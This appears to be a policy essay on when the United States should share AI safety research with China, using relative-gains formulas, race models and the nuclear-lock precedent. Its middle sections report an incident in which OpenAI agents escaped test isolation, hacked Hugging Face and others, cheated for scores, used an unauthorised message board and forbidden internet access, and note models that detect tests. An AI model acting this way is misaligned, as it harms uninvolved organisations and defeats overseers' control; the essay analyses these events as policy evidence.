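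Several authors rely on the argument that the marginal effect on capabilities is low. Guest and Williams presume that this is true of discussing recently published research. Bucknall and colleagues think that shared software and computing infrastructure may add little to the large stock that AI developers already have. Hendrycks and Mazeika apply the argument to their own earlier work on text-based games that test whether AI agents behave morally. To run the experiments in a reasonable time, the team had modified a popular software library to make a language model generate text more efficiently. This also helped capabilities research, but Hendrycks and Mazeika judged the marginal impact to be low because other tools already gave similar speedups.

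The argument supports sharing the basic method of human feedback. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published it in 2017, so an American scientist who explains it to a Chinese colleague today reveals almost nothing new. The argument does not extend to unpublished refinements, because Guest and Williams include the details of techniques for enhancing human feedback among the work that makes systems both safer and more capable.

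The reply is persuasive for textbook material but harder to apply elsewhere. To estimate what a rival would gain, a state has to know what the rival's laboratories can already do, and they keep much of that secret. Researchers also leave failed attempts and practical tricks out of their papers, so talking with them can teach a rival more than reading the papers. And an official who approves fifty exchanges, each with a negligible effect, may not notice that the effects add up.

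Sharing a method that a rival already knows adds as little to its safety as to its capabilities. The best candidates for sharing are methods that the rival lacks and that would do little for it except prevent accidents. Identifying them requires estimating the safety and capability gains against the same baseline, and none of these authors has done that for a particular method and a particular rival.

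### Have the low-spillover candidates passed the test?

Guest and Williams give reasons, but no measurements, for expecting little spillover from anomaly detection, power aversion and multi-agent safety.

Anomaly detection has been described as a safeguard that does little for performance and may even slow a system down with false alarms. Hendrycks and Mazeika found some evidence for this when they plotted how well image classifiers detected anomalies against their accuracy on ImageNet. Among ordinary classifiers, the more accurate ones also tended to be better detectors, but detection could be improved without a substantial gain in accuracy. This shows low spillover, though only for image classifiers from 2022 or earlier. Ren and colleagues left anomaly detection out because it had no well-established benchmarks, and the four benchmarks that Wang and colleagues audited do not cover it either.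 The result may not hold for a detector that watches an AI agent through hours of work on a computer.

Hendrycks and Mazeika also considered how anomaly detection could do harm. A system that can detect its own uncertainty might select the most informative examples to learn from, which could speed up its training, but they had seen little such crossover. They were more concerned that a totalitarian government could use AI-powered detectors to entrench its rule, although they thought the benefits outweighed that risk. A test of capability spillover would miss this use. It could also miss the effect on deployment, since a company with a reliable detector may run a system that it would otherwise keep switched off.

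There is less evidence on power aversion. Guest and Williams argue that a system trained to avoid gathering influence might be worse at tasks that require influence, so the method would hardly strengthen a rival. The closest measurement comes from MACHIAVELLI, in which more capable models tended to seek more power in text-based games. But it compared models without training any of them to avoid power, so it does not show how such training would affect a model's other abilities. If the training does make a system less useful, a rival may decline to use it for the same reason that developers avoid adversarial training. Hendrycks and Mazeika expect some people to want power-seeking systems because they would be more useful.

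The claim that multi-agent safety research has low capability spillover rests only on an argument, which has weakened as developers have built more systems out of several agents. Guest and Williams reason that this research improves the interactions between AI systems rather than the systems themselves. But when a developer runs many copies of a model as a team, better interaction is a capability because it lets the team take on larger tasks. Hendrycks and Mazeika include cooperation between AI systems among their research priorities only if it respects their limit on externalities, so they do not take low spillover for granted. A researcher could test for spillover by giving a team of agents ordinary office or programming tasks, with and without the safety method, and comparing how many they finish. None of these authors reports such a trial.

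## Testing for gains in relative power

A safety method with no capability spillover can still help one state more than another. Suppose a new detector reliably spots AI agents that have broken into a power grid's control systems. It makes no model more capable, but a country with a poorly defended grid benefits from it more than a country with a well-defended one. Conversely, a method might make every model more useful without changing the balance between two states, because both gain equally. A state that worries about its relative power therefore has to look at relative gains, meaning its own gains from cooperation compared with its rival's.

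### Why a state may refuse a deal that benefits it

Political scientists argued over this problem around the end of the Cold War. Liberal institutionalists held that states will cooperate when each expects to end up better off, and that the main obstacle is the fear of cheating. Joseph Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation*, replied that a state may refuse even when it is sure the other side will keep its word. No authority stands above states to protect them from each other. A partner may become an enemy, and if it gained more from the deal, it will be a stronger enemy. Grieco expressed this in a formula:

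U = V − k(W − V)

V is what the state gains, W is what its rival gains, and k is the weight the state places on the gap between the two gains. U is what the deal is worth to the state after accounting for that gap, and the state accepts the deal if U is above zero. A state with a k of 0 cares only about its own gain, while a state with a k of 1 counts every unit of the gap as a unit lost.

Suppose the leading state in AI could share a safety method in an exchange worth 4 to itself and 10 to its rival, in arbitrary units. The leader gains because the rival's researchers find mistakes in the method, and the rival gains more because it had nothing comparable. For the leader, U is 4 − 6k, where k is the weight it gives to the 6-unit difference in gains, so it would share only if k is below 0.67. A leader with a k of 1 would value the exchange at −2 and refuse it, even though sharing would leave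 it 4 units better off.

Now suppose the method also prevents an accident in which each state would lose 4. The gains rise to 8 and 14, but the gap is still 6. U becomes 8 − 6k and the limit on k rises to 1.33, so the leader with a k of 1 now accepts. The benefit of 4 could also come from lowering the chance of a disaster by one percentage point, if each state would lose 400 in that disaster.

The rival values the deal at 10 + 6k, so it wants the deal more if it cares more about relative power. Its enthusiasm is therefore poor evidence that the deal is good for the leader.

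Grieco expected k to be higher between long-term adversaries than between allies, and higher on security matters than on economic ones. He also expected it to rise when a state's relative power was declining or when gains in one area could easily be turned into power in another. Most of these conditions apply to the United States and China on AI. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports Donald Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins", which implies a very high k. But nobody has measured k for either government, so the formula can only show which estimates a decision depends on.

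### The number of rivals and the use of force

Duncan Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, accepted that concern about relative gains obstructs cooperation between two states, but showed that the effect weakens as more states compete. A state that refuses to cooperate may fall behind others that keep cooperating among themselves. If the leader in the first example had five rivals that worried it equally and shared its method with one, that rival would gain 10 and the other four nothing. The average rival would gain 2, less than the leader's 4, so a leader that cared about its relative position would have an extra reason to share.

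Snidal also found that relative gains matter much less when the two sides are not already in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by refusing to cooperate whatever the other does. Some safety work seems to fall outside that dilemma, because a state that stops its own models from escaping human control benefits even if its rival does nothing.

In *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, Robert Powell (1991) asked why a state would care about the gap. The states in his model want only to do well for themselves, and they decide first whether to cooperate and later whether to attack. A state that gained more from cooperation is more likely to win a war. States therefore turn down unequal deals when the losses from fighting are low enough to make war tempting, because they fear what the other will do with its gains, but they accept the same deals when a state would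 lose more by fighting than it could win. In Powell's argument, k depends on whether a rival can turn its gain into force and how much it would lose by using that force.

Snidal's reply gives limited reassurance about AI, because American and Chinese developers make the most powerful models and each government mainly watches the other. Powell's reply is more useful, because nuclear weapons would make a major war between the two ruinous, which should keep k low unless AI undermines deterrence. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung report in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that analysts disagree about whether it will. Some fear that advanced AI could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defence. The political scientist James Fearon argues that states could defeat such efforts with countermeasures that even superintelligence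 would struggle to overcome. Rendall and colleagues add that unjustified fears of a first strike could still make states quick to fire in a crisis.

Cyberattacks are cheaper than other kinds of force, and states use them without going to war. By Powell's reasoning, a leader should worry more about giving away a method that helps find software flaws than one that helps a rival's factories, even if the factory method is worth more money.

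The length of the leader's lead also matters. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, wrote in November 2026 that American developers are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). A transfer that advances the follower by a month would use up a sixth of a six-month lead, but only a sixtieth of a five-year one. A short lead also means the follower will soon have much of the knowledge anyway. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that AI leads do not last, citing a performance gap between American and Chinese systems that fell from nine to two percent in 13 months. That figure comes from an index published in early 2025, and a gap in test scores does not translate directly into months or military power.

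### What race models imply about disclosure

Another concern from formal models of technology races is that a change in the gap, or in what each side knows about it, could make both sides less careful. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is "enmity". If e is 1, a team considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

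If two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by d, the follower has to set its safety slightly more than d below the leader's to win. Its expected payoff would then be just under s − d, where s is the leader's safety, compared with s(1 − e) if it let the leader win, where e is the enmity between the teams. The follower has no reason to overtake as long as s is no higher than d ÷ e, so the leader can choose any safety level up to that limit without being overtaken. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.6, the limit is 0.5, which leaves a 50% chance of disaster. If the lead shrinks to 0.15, the limit falls to 0.25 and the chance of disaster rises to 75%. Halving the enmity as well would bring the chance of disaster back to 50%.

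A leader could use this to argue against sharing anything that helps a rival catch up. But the model leaves out the aim of shared safety research, which is to let both teams be safer at the same speed. Enmity is also fixed in the model, although working together might reduce it.

Information raises the danger in this model because teams that have it can see whether cutting safety will change the result. Suppose e is 1 and the two teams' capabilities are random numbers between 0 and 1. If neither team knows any capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. If both teams know both capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead, which averages one-third, so the average chance of disaster is about 67%. Teams are more careful when they know the gap is wide, but this does not offset how much they cut safety when they know it is narrow.

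As Guest and Williams noted, *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, found that disclosure adds to the danger only in highly "decisive" contests, where a small lead gives a large advantage. This is compatible with the earlier model's result, because the highest score always wins in that model, making it as decisive as possible. When luck plays a larger part, a follower that learns it is slightly behind cannot rely on a small cut in safety to put it ahead.

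It is unclear which kind of race AI development is. A small lead could compound if AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors, which would make the race more decisive, but leaks, publication and theft would make it less decisive. Guest and Williams also point out that a race may be most intense when each side overestimates the other, though they doubt that disclosure would reliably correct this. Both models assume that developers are coherent actors maximising their expected payoff, which is a doubtful description of a government and several competing companies.

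### The case for protecting the American lead

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, argued at a panel reported by VOA that the closeness of the race complicates cooperation. The United States is ahead, he said, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. He thought the limited results of the September summit might already be close to the most the two countries could achieve. McGuire thought dialogue could still help both governments understand the risks of advanced AI and build some confidence between them. Those benefits require little technical sharing, so his argument casts more doubt on the prospects for a large exchange of methods than for a small exchange of warnings.

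*The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) is more hopeful, arguing that defining urgent safety concerns and sharing AI research may help the two governments keep human control over AI despite their competition.

Amodei wants both a lead over rival states and an agreement with them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for slower improvement in AI capabilities so that safety work could keep up. He said he was convinced because AI was advancing much faster now that it was helping to build the next generation of AI, and because a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed three steps. First, companies would let outside evaluators work inside them with employee-like access. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked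 progress. Third, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, while taking the difficulty of verification seriously.

Amodei wrote that any AI slowdown must be "limited by the lead" over authoritarian states, as quoted by Shultz (2026) in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*. If American companies slowed down more than that, he argued, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would overtake them and run the alignment risks that the American companies were trying to prevent. If those projects avoided an accident, they could dominate democracies militarily, for instance with AI-driven drones. He therefore supports restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China and strengthening protection against model theft and distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic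 co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. In his follow-up essay of 30 November, quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), he wrote that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

Amodei fears both a Chinese AI system that its developers cannot control and one that they can control. Better alignment techniques would make the first less likely and the second more useful to an army, so someone with both fears cannot easily decide whether to give China those techniques. Sharing verification research is easier to support because it does little to improve military drones. Agreement on biological weapons is also easier. Shultz reports that Amodei told CBS News the United States and China could probably sign a treaty banning the use of AI to make them.

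Shultz complains that Amodei offers no evidence that people in China are unconcerned about losing control of AI, and that recent incidents contradict Amodei's claim that American companies are carefully preventing it. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei has not adequately demonstrated the danger of a Chinese lead. A country can lead in test scores and lag in robotics or electricity supply. It would also still need minerals for drones, factories, and trained engineers and soldiers. Bauschard also warns that Beijing could respond to an overwhelming American lead by acting before it becomes permanent.

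Rendall and colleagues make a similar argument using the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make another feel threatened. In their view, China does not yet seem bent on a race to superintelligence, so the United States should avoid provoking a race and work on safety both alone and with others. If they are right, refusing to share can also make a state less secure. But their argument depends on reading Chinese intentions correctly, and McGuire and Amodei are unwilling to rely on that.

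Computing power gives another reason to think that sharing research changes little. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimated in November 2025 that the United States had ten times as much computing power as China, which gave it a lead of one to two years, and that most technical advances in one country soon reached the other. The essay was about domestic safety rules, but the same reasoning applies to shared research. Its estimate of the lead is longer than Amodei's more recent one, and a leader relying on it would probably approve sharing too much research.

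### The objection that safety preserves an American lead

Chinese critics can read the same proposals as an attempt to keep China behind. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's plan an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", as quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Beijing says it takes AI safety seriously but has objected to measures that could restrict its ability to catch up, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. George Chen of The Asia Group, an American advisory firm, told The Straits Times that China sees Washington's "zero sum" mindset as the main problem.

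Grieco's formula also applies to the follower. Suppose both states accept the same speed limit on AI development, and it prevents an accident worth 4 to each. The leader loses 1 in progress, while the follower loses 3 because it also gives up a chance to draw level. The leader's net gain is 3 and the follower's is 1. For the follower, U is 1 − 2k, so it refuses if k is above 0.5, even if it fully believes in the danger.

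Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, accepts that China will not agree to slow down on terms that leave it permanently in second place. He concludes that the United States should be ready to threaten trade restrictions to obtain a mutual deal, though such a threat is unlikely to ease Chinese suspicions.

American proposals often combine cooperation with efforts to stay ahead. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want to prepare for cooperation on the risks of automated AI research. They also want to extend the American lead, partly to buy time for managing those risks and partly to gain leverage in negotiations. Their full report, published by the think tank IFP, recommends using the dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capability and to prepare ways of verifying them. Someone can sincerely want both cooperation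 and a lead, but a Chinese official has good reason to ask which would take priority if they conflicted.

The objection is strongest against limits on development and chips. It is weaker against shared research, because a state can use a published test without agreeing to slow its own AI development. It could still apply if the leader shares only methods that favour its own models, or insists on a safety standard that only its own companies already meet. A follower would have more reason to trust the exchange if its researchers helped choose the topics and could withhold methods on the same terms as the leader.

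### How strict the rule should be

An official who allowed "no advantage in relative power" would share something only if the rival gained no more than the official's own state. This is the same as making k infinitely large in Grieco's formula. The official would refuse to share the method that prevents an accident, and would refuse a deal worth 100 to the official's own state and 101 to the rival. If both states followed this rule, they could agree only to deals in which they gained exactly the same amount.

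The strict rule protects against bad estimates. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that measures of its capabilities are imprecise and often wrong. In the accident example, if the rival's real gain is 20 rather than 14, the limit on k drops from 1.33 to 0.67. Officials who refuse all sharing with unequal gains avoid that mistake, but they also give up protection against accidents, including those that start in the rival's laboratories.

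Even people who want to keep the lead accept a looser test. Amodei would let democracies use up their lead for safety, provided they do not fall behind. Fist and colleagues want policies that avoid *systematically* disadvantaging cautious developers and countries, which allows an occasional small loss. When the United States shared the design of locks for nuclear weapons with the Soviet Union, it accepted that the Soviets would benefit.

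A more workable threshold would limit the loss of lead instead of forbidding it. The loss could be measured in weeks, since people already describe the lead in months. A method that brings the rival forward by one week shortens a 12-month lead by about 2% and a six-month lead by about 4%. A government could cap the total loss from all exchanges at, say, three weeks a year, so that many small losses could not add up unnoticed. Within that cap, it would share the methods that prevent the most harm for each week lost. The right cap would depend on how serious the government thinks the shared danger is.

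Some gains need a separate limit because a rival could quickly turn them into force. An official could draw on Bauschard's questions about what it means to lead and ask whether the advantage is offensive or defensive, whether it works outside a benchmark and at scale, whether it would defeat the other side's countermeasures and how long it would last. A method that would let a rival's cyberattacks succeed against existing defences should stay secret even if sharing it would shorten the general lead by only a day.

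Officials can also change the deal. Grieco expected cooperation to last when the partners' gains were roughly balanced, so the state that stands to gain less can ask for something in return. Suppose the rival shares records of its own AI failures, which are worth 3 to the leader, and loses nothing by doing so.

| Deal | Leader's gain (V) | Rival's gain (W) | Leader accepts if k is below |
|---|---|---|---|
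| Method alone | 4 | 10 | 0.67 |
| Method that also prevents an accident | 8 | 14 | 1.33 |
| The same, with the rival's failure records in return | 11 | 14 | 3.67 |

The rival still gains more in every row, so the strict rule would forbid all three deals. The failure records raise the leader's gain and narrow the gap between its gain and the rival's.

The value of avoiding an accident can matter even more. If it were 40 for each state instead of 4, the method would be worth 44 to the leader and 50 to the rival, and the leader would accept at any k below 7.33 without asking for anything in return. This holds only if both states are exposed to the accident and the method makes it less likely.

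## Testing for a shared danger

Giving away a safety method protects the giver only if the rival's accidents would harm the giver too. The argument for sharing an alignment technique has four premises:

1. The rival could lose control of a powerful AI system, and this would harm the state that shares the technique.
2. The technique makes such a loss of control less likely.
3. The rival would use the technique, and would not otherwise have it in time.
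4. The expected benefit exceeds the strategic cost, meaning the power the rival gains.

The benefit of sharing a technique depends on several estimates multiplied together, so one very low estimate can remove most of it. For illustration, suppose the rival has a 10% chance of losing control of a system in the next decade, and a 50% chance of seriously harming the sharing state if it does. Suppose also that the rival has a 50% chance of adopting the technique, which would cut the danger by a fifth. Sharing then lowers the state's own chance of serious harm by 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.005, or half a percentage point. That reduction matters a great deal if the harm is a catastrophe, but very little if it is a week of repairs at one company.

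### Could a rival's accident harm outsiders?

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws, with fewer safeguards than its products have. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents escaped their isolation and ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers. They obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform, and gained a foothold in a customer's application at another cloud company, Modal.

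Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI did not notice the suspicious activity until 19 July, and connected it to Hugging Face the next day.

No human had directed the agents to do this. They were looking for answers to the test in Hugging Face's datasets, according to Fortune (2026). Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". In reasoning recorded by OpenAI, an agent called an attack on Hugging Face arguably unauthorised, but the intrusion went ahead.

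The incident is good evidence that one developer's agents can damage an organisation that had no part in the test, which is a modest version of the first premise. It also shows that the danger does not come only from China. Khalid (2026) points out in *U.S.-China AI Security Talks Need Shared Rules Not Grievances* that no Chinese model, laboratory or engineer was involved. A Chinese official could use the same four premises to argue for giving safety techniques to American companies.

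The incident is much weaker evidence that people will lose control of AI catastrophically. The agents were trying to pass a test, and they often got in each other's way. OpenAI stopped the tests and quarantined the model mainly responsible, which people could not do in a catastrophic loss of control. The company reported that its customers' data and its products were not affected. The outside evidence is also limited. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period ends before the agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

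The evidence that AI could cause a catastrophe is mostly theoretical arguments and expert opinion. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. They also cite a review from that year by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that such AI poses a large threat to humanity's existence or that it poses none. If a superintelligent system escaped control, it could spread copies of itself across the internet, so it might matter little which country had built it.

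A smaller accident could also become dangerous if a government mistook it for an attack. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that OpenAI's agents had also hacked into an Australian government data portal. It quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who thought it was unclear how Washington or Beijing could assure the other that a similar intrusion was not deliberate. Prompt notification would help, but so would a technique that prevented the intrusion.

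### Would the technique work, and would the rival use it?

OpenAI's investigation identified some of the faults that an alignment technique would have to correct. The agents had cheated to obtain higher scores, communicated without permission, taken on one another's goals and kept working on tasks that seemed impossible. The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had answered correctly before the incident. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on an unauthorised message board. Training agents to stop when they cannot find a permitted solution might therefore have removed a major cause of the incident.

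It is harder to show that such training would work. Rendall and colleagues note that the most advanced systems can often detect tests, and sometimes behave differently as a result. A method could therefore produce good behaviour in tests but fail during real work. A developer who rewards an agent for stopping also does not learn why it stopped, and so cannot be sure what it will do in a new situation. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that states could share techniques that "reliably" reduce the risk of a system copying and improving itself without human approval, provided that sharing them reveals no sensitive information. But reliability is difficult to establish, especially for dangers nobody has yet observed.

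A rival would have a selfish reason to use a safety technique that works, since an uncontrolled system is likely to harm its owner too. OpenAI's agents, for example, damaged OpenAI's own infrastructure as well as Hugging Face's. Chinese leaders have also expressed concern. At a Shanghai conference in July, Xi Jinping urged countries to set up technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems for AI, according to Xiao.

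Such statements do not prove that Chinese developers would adopt an American method. A developer may reject a technique because it makes models slower or less useful, or because the developer suspects it contains a hidden weakness. American officials would struggle to check whether developers had adopted the method. As War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) notes, the dialogue and incident channel agreed in September had no means of enforcement or verification.

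Even a willing organisation may fail to act on what it knows. In late May, one OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and forbidden internet access. The leaders handling a related security problem in early July did not know about the board or understand its significance. If a foreign government shared an excellent warning method, the recipient could likewise fail to act on what it revealed.

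The rival might also obtain the technique without help. Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project led Toby Ord to expect that the key ideas of advanced AI would leak even from a project with equally strict security, leaving rivals close behind (Hatz 2025, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*). If he is right, sharing an alignment technique mainly gets it to the rival sooner, which could still be worthwhile if the dangerous period comes before the rival would otherwise have it.

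The fourth premise, about the downsides of sharing, requires the tests for capability spillover and relative gains. The benefit of sharing also depends on how many other developers there are. If ten developers are equally likely to cause the same disaster, making one of them perfectly safe removes only a tenth of the danger. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon. This favours publishing a technique over giving it to one government, provided the technique is safe to publish.

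### What permissive action links suggest

All four premises were plausible when the United States shared the basic designs of permissive action links, the locks on nuclear weapons, with the Soviet Union. An unauthorised Soviet launch could have killed Americans, and a lock made such a launch less likely. Soviet leaders had their own reasons to want control of their weapons. A lock also did not increase a missile's range or explosive force.

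In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), Jeffrey Ding used such transfers to study when rivals share safety technology. His cases include successes and failures in American cooperation on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union (later Russia) and China. According to Hatz, he found that the outcome depends on how complex the technology is and how much the two sides trust each other. Complex devices require close technical cooperation, which risks exposing each side's sensitive information.

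The design of the locks helps to explain this. An early link was essentially a coded switch that kept the arming circuit open. An engineer could describe the principle without explaining how the bomb worked, and the other side could build its own version. Engineers later built the links deeper into the weapon. To help a rival install one of these, they might have to discuss the surrounding electronics and how an intruder could bypass the lock. Each side could then learn about the other's weapon.

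Ding raises the possibility of permissive action links for AI. Alignment work includes both kinds of help:

| What one state might share | Closer to which kind of link? | What the recipient would need |
|---|---|---|
| A rule that a person must approve certain actions | Early | A description |
| A warning that impossible tasks can lead agents to break rules | Early | A description and perhaps a short incident report |
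| A method for training agents to stop when stuck | Between the two | The method, then adjustments for its own models and training data |
| A monitor that looks for misconduct in an agent's written reasoning | Later | Examples of misconduct, and details of the models and systems involved |

OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to improve its own monitor. Giving a rival that monitor in a useful form could mean giving it records of how OpenAI trains and tests its agents. The general lesson about impossible tasks is much easier to separate from OpenAI's systems. Alignment work therefore doesn't all belong in one category, but the techniques that act on the model itself are mostly closer to the later links.

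Close technical contact is also hard to arrange at present. The United States and China jointly opened a nuclear security centre outside Beijing in 2016, but strategic competition has since derailed official engagement on nuclear security, according to NTI (2026), an American non-profit organisation. Experts from the two countries still met at the centre in July 2026. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) uses the example of the nuclear locks to argue that a record of such contact between specialists can be critical to later cooperation. For now, RAND considers it safer to discuss risk management protocols or incident reporting than technical matters, because technical help might also advance China's AI capabilities.

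The comparison is weak on this point because a lock affects a weapon only when someone tries to use it, while alignment training affects everything a model does, including its ordinary work.

### An aligned system still serves its owner

A hostile government would benefit from AI that reliably follows its orders. Rendall and colleagues expect states and their leaders to demand systems that serve their own interests, not humanity's. They warn that competition for power between such systems could lead to catastrophe even if every system is aligned. On this view, by sharing safety research, the United States could prevent a Chinese accident but also make a deliberate Chinese attack more effective.

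One reply is that a state can deter or bargain with a government that controls its weapons, but can do neither with an AI system that its own government cannot control. The nuclear locks strengthened Moscow's command over its arsenal. The United States could accept this because it already relied on deterrence to prevent an authorised launch, whereas deterrence would not necessarily stop a rogue officer.

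The reply is weaker where deterrence is weak. Cyberattacks, for example, are hard to deter, and better alignment could make them more precise. If a rival's generals are holding back an AI weapon only because they cannot trust it, an alignment technique could also lead them to deploy it. If they would deploy it anyway, the technique may prevent an accident without putting more weapons in the field.

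An official can reduce this problem by sharing techniques that restrict a system rather than those that make it follow complicated orders. A method that stops agents from copying themselves without approval does little to help an army choose targets, while a general method for making agents carry out a commander's intentions could help a great deal. The distinction is imperfect because an army may be more willing to use agents that stay where it puts them.

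### Safer systems may encourage faster deployment

People sometimes take more risks when they are better protected, as when a driver with better brakes drives faster. This is called risk compensation, and it could cancel the benefit of sharing even if the rival has no hostile aims.

In 2022, Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe modeled international technology races. Hatz explains that they took the choice between gaining power and avoiding catastrophe from nuclear arms races, and uncertainty and the advantage of finishing first from patent races. They found that investment in safety can increase the overall risk by encouraging states to deploy less mature systems sooner, and that closely matched competitors are particularly dangerous.

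A much simpler model, with invented numbers, shows how this can happen. Let x be how widely a state deploys an AI system, from 0 for not at all to 1 for everywhere. The benefit is x − x²/2, so each additional use is worth less than the last. The chance of an accident is rx, where r is the danger at full deployment, and an accident costs the state 10. The state chooses x to maximise:

x − x²/2 − 10rx

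The best choice is x = 1 − 10r, the point at which the value of a little more deployment equals the added risk. A safety technique lowers r, but the state responds by raising x.

| Danger at full deployment (r) | Deployment chosen (x) | Chance of an accident (rx) |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 0.2 | 1.6% |
| 5% | 0.5 | 2.5% |
| 2% | 0.8 | 1.6% |
| 1% | 0.9 | 0.9% |

A technique that reduces r from 8% to 5% raises the chance of an accident from 1.6% to 2.5%. The state that deploys the system is still better off, because it gets more use out of it. Its neighbours face more danger and may get nothing in return. A modest improvement can therefore be worse for them than none, and they become safer than before only if r falls below 2%.

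Competition can reverse this result. Suppose the fear of falling behind adds 0.8x to the benefit of deployment. The state now deploys the system everywhere even when r is 8%, so the chance of an accident is 8%. Reducing r to 5% then reduces the chance of an accident to 5%, because the state can't deploy the system any more widely. The model leaves out that the state might still bring forward its next system, but the example shows that sharing can help most when a rival is already taking the greatest risks.

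Some of what happened at OpenAI resembles risk compensation. In early July, after agents had caused an outage, the company blocked one route they had used, rebuilt the affected service and restarted its cybersecurity tests. The agents got back onto the internet within days and then attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI had not yet understood the wider problem, so a partial repair allowed dangerous work to resume. After the attack, it delayed some of its most advanced training while it improved its safeguards. This also shows that a developer's pace can depend on how safe it thinks its systems are.

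Rendall and colleagues add that apparent success in aligning AI could make governments and companies complacent. They compare this to nuclear deterrence, which people may trust too much because it has not yet failed. To reduce that risk, a state sharing a technique could explain where the technique fails as well as where it works. It could also ask the rival to limit deployment in return, though it would need a way to verify that the rival complied.

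### Misuse by non-state actors

Criminals and terrorists are a danger even if both governments keep control of their own AI. A group could use an American model to attack China or a Chinese model to attack the United States. Such a group may also be harder to deter than a state, since it may have no territory or economy to lose.

Both governments say they want to prevent this. In May 2026, Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol, particularly "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*, an AFP report, connects the concern to Mythos, a model Anthropic had withheld from the public to keep hackers from exploiting it. In July, the chair's statement at the Shanghai conference called for more cooperation against the abuse of AI by terrorists, extremists and transnational criminal networks,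 according to Xiao. The Chinese account of the September summit also mentioned jointly preventing "misuse and abuse", according to War on the Rocks.

Cooperation of this kind has precedents. Bucknall and colleagues cite Chinese and American agreements to combat money laundering through cryptocurrency. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons is a larger example, although it aimed to stop weapons spreading to other states. According to Hatz's summary, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and saw a common interest in limiting further spread. They also doubt that a similar agreement on AI is likely until the major powers share an understanding of what would make AI stable.

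The shared interest favours research on safeguards between a model and its users, such as training models to refuse dangerous requests, detecting suspicious use and checking the identity of customers who want sensitive capabilities. A government can switch off such safeguards for its own army, so sharing them gives that army little it did not already have. This largely avoids the objection that an aligned system still serves its owner. Xiao's proposal to make the two states' watermarking systems compatible has a similar advantage, since it would help police in both countries investigate fraud and deepfakes.

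Sharing these methods can also help the giver more when the recipient's safeguards are poor. Suppose each country has an equally capable model available, and the giver's refuses 99% of dangerous requests while the recipient's refuses 40%. A criminal will use the recipient's model, so raising the giver's refusal rate to 99.9% would achieve almost nothing, but raising the recipient's to 95% would make both countries safer.

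Open-weight release makes misuse much harder to prevent. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot check who runs a copy, monitor what they do or stop them from removing the model's refusals. Safeguards for these models have to work before release or survive attempts to remove them. For example, a developer could leave dangerous material out of the training data or decide after testing not to publish the weights. Researchers could also develop training methods that make dangerous abilities harder to restore.

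Open weights are also a politically difficult subject. Xiao describes Silicon Valley's shock at how close Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had come to the leading American models. Debate followed over whether Chinese companies had copied American capabilities, and Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions. China's commerce ministry accused Washington of double standards. Beijing could therefore see an American proposal to restrict open weights for public safety as an attempt to suppress a competitor.

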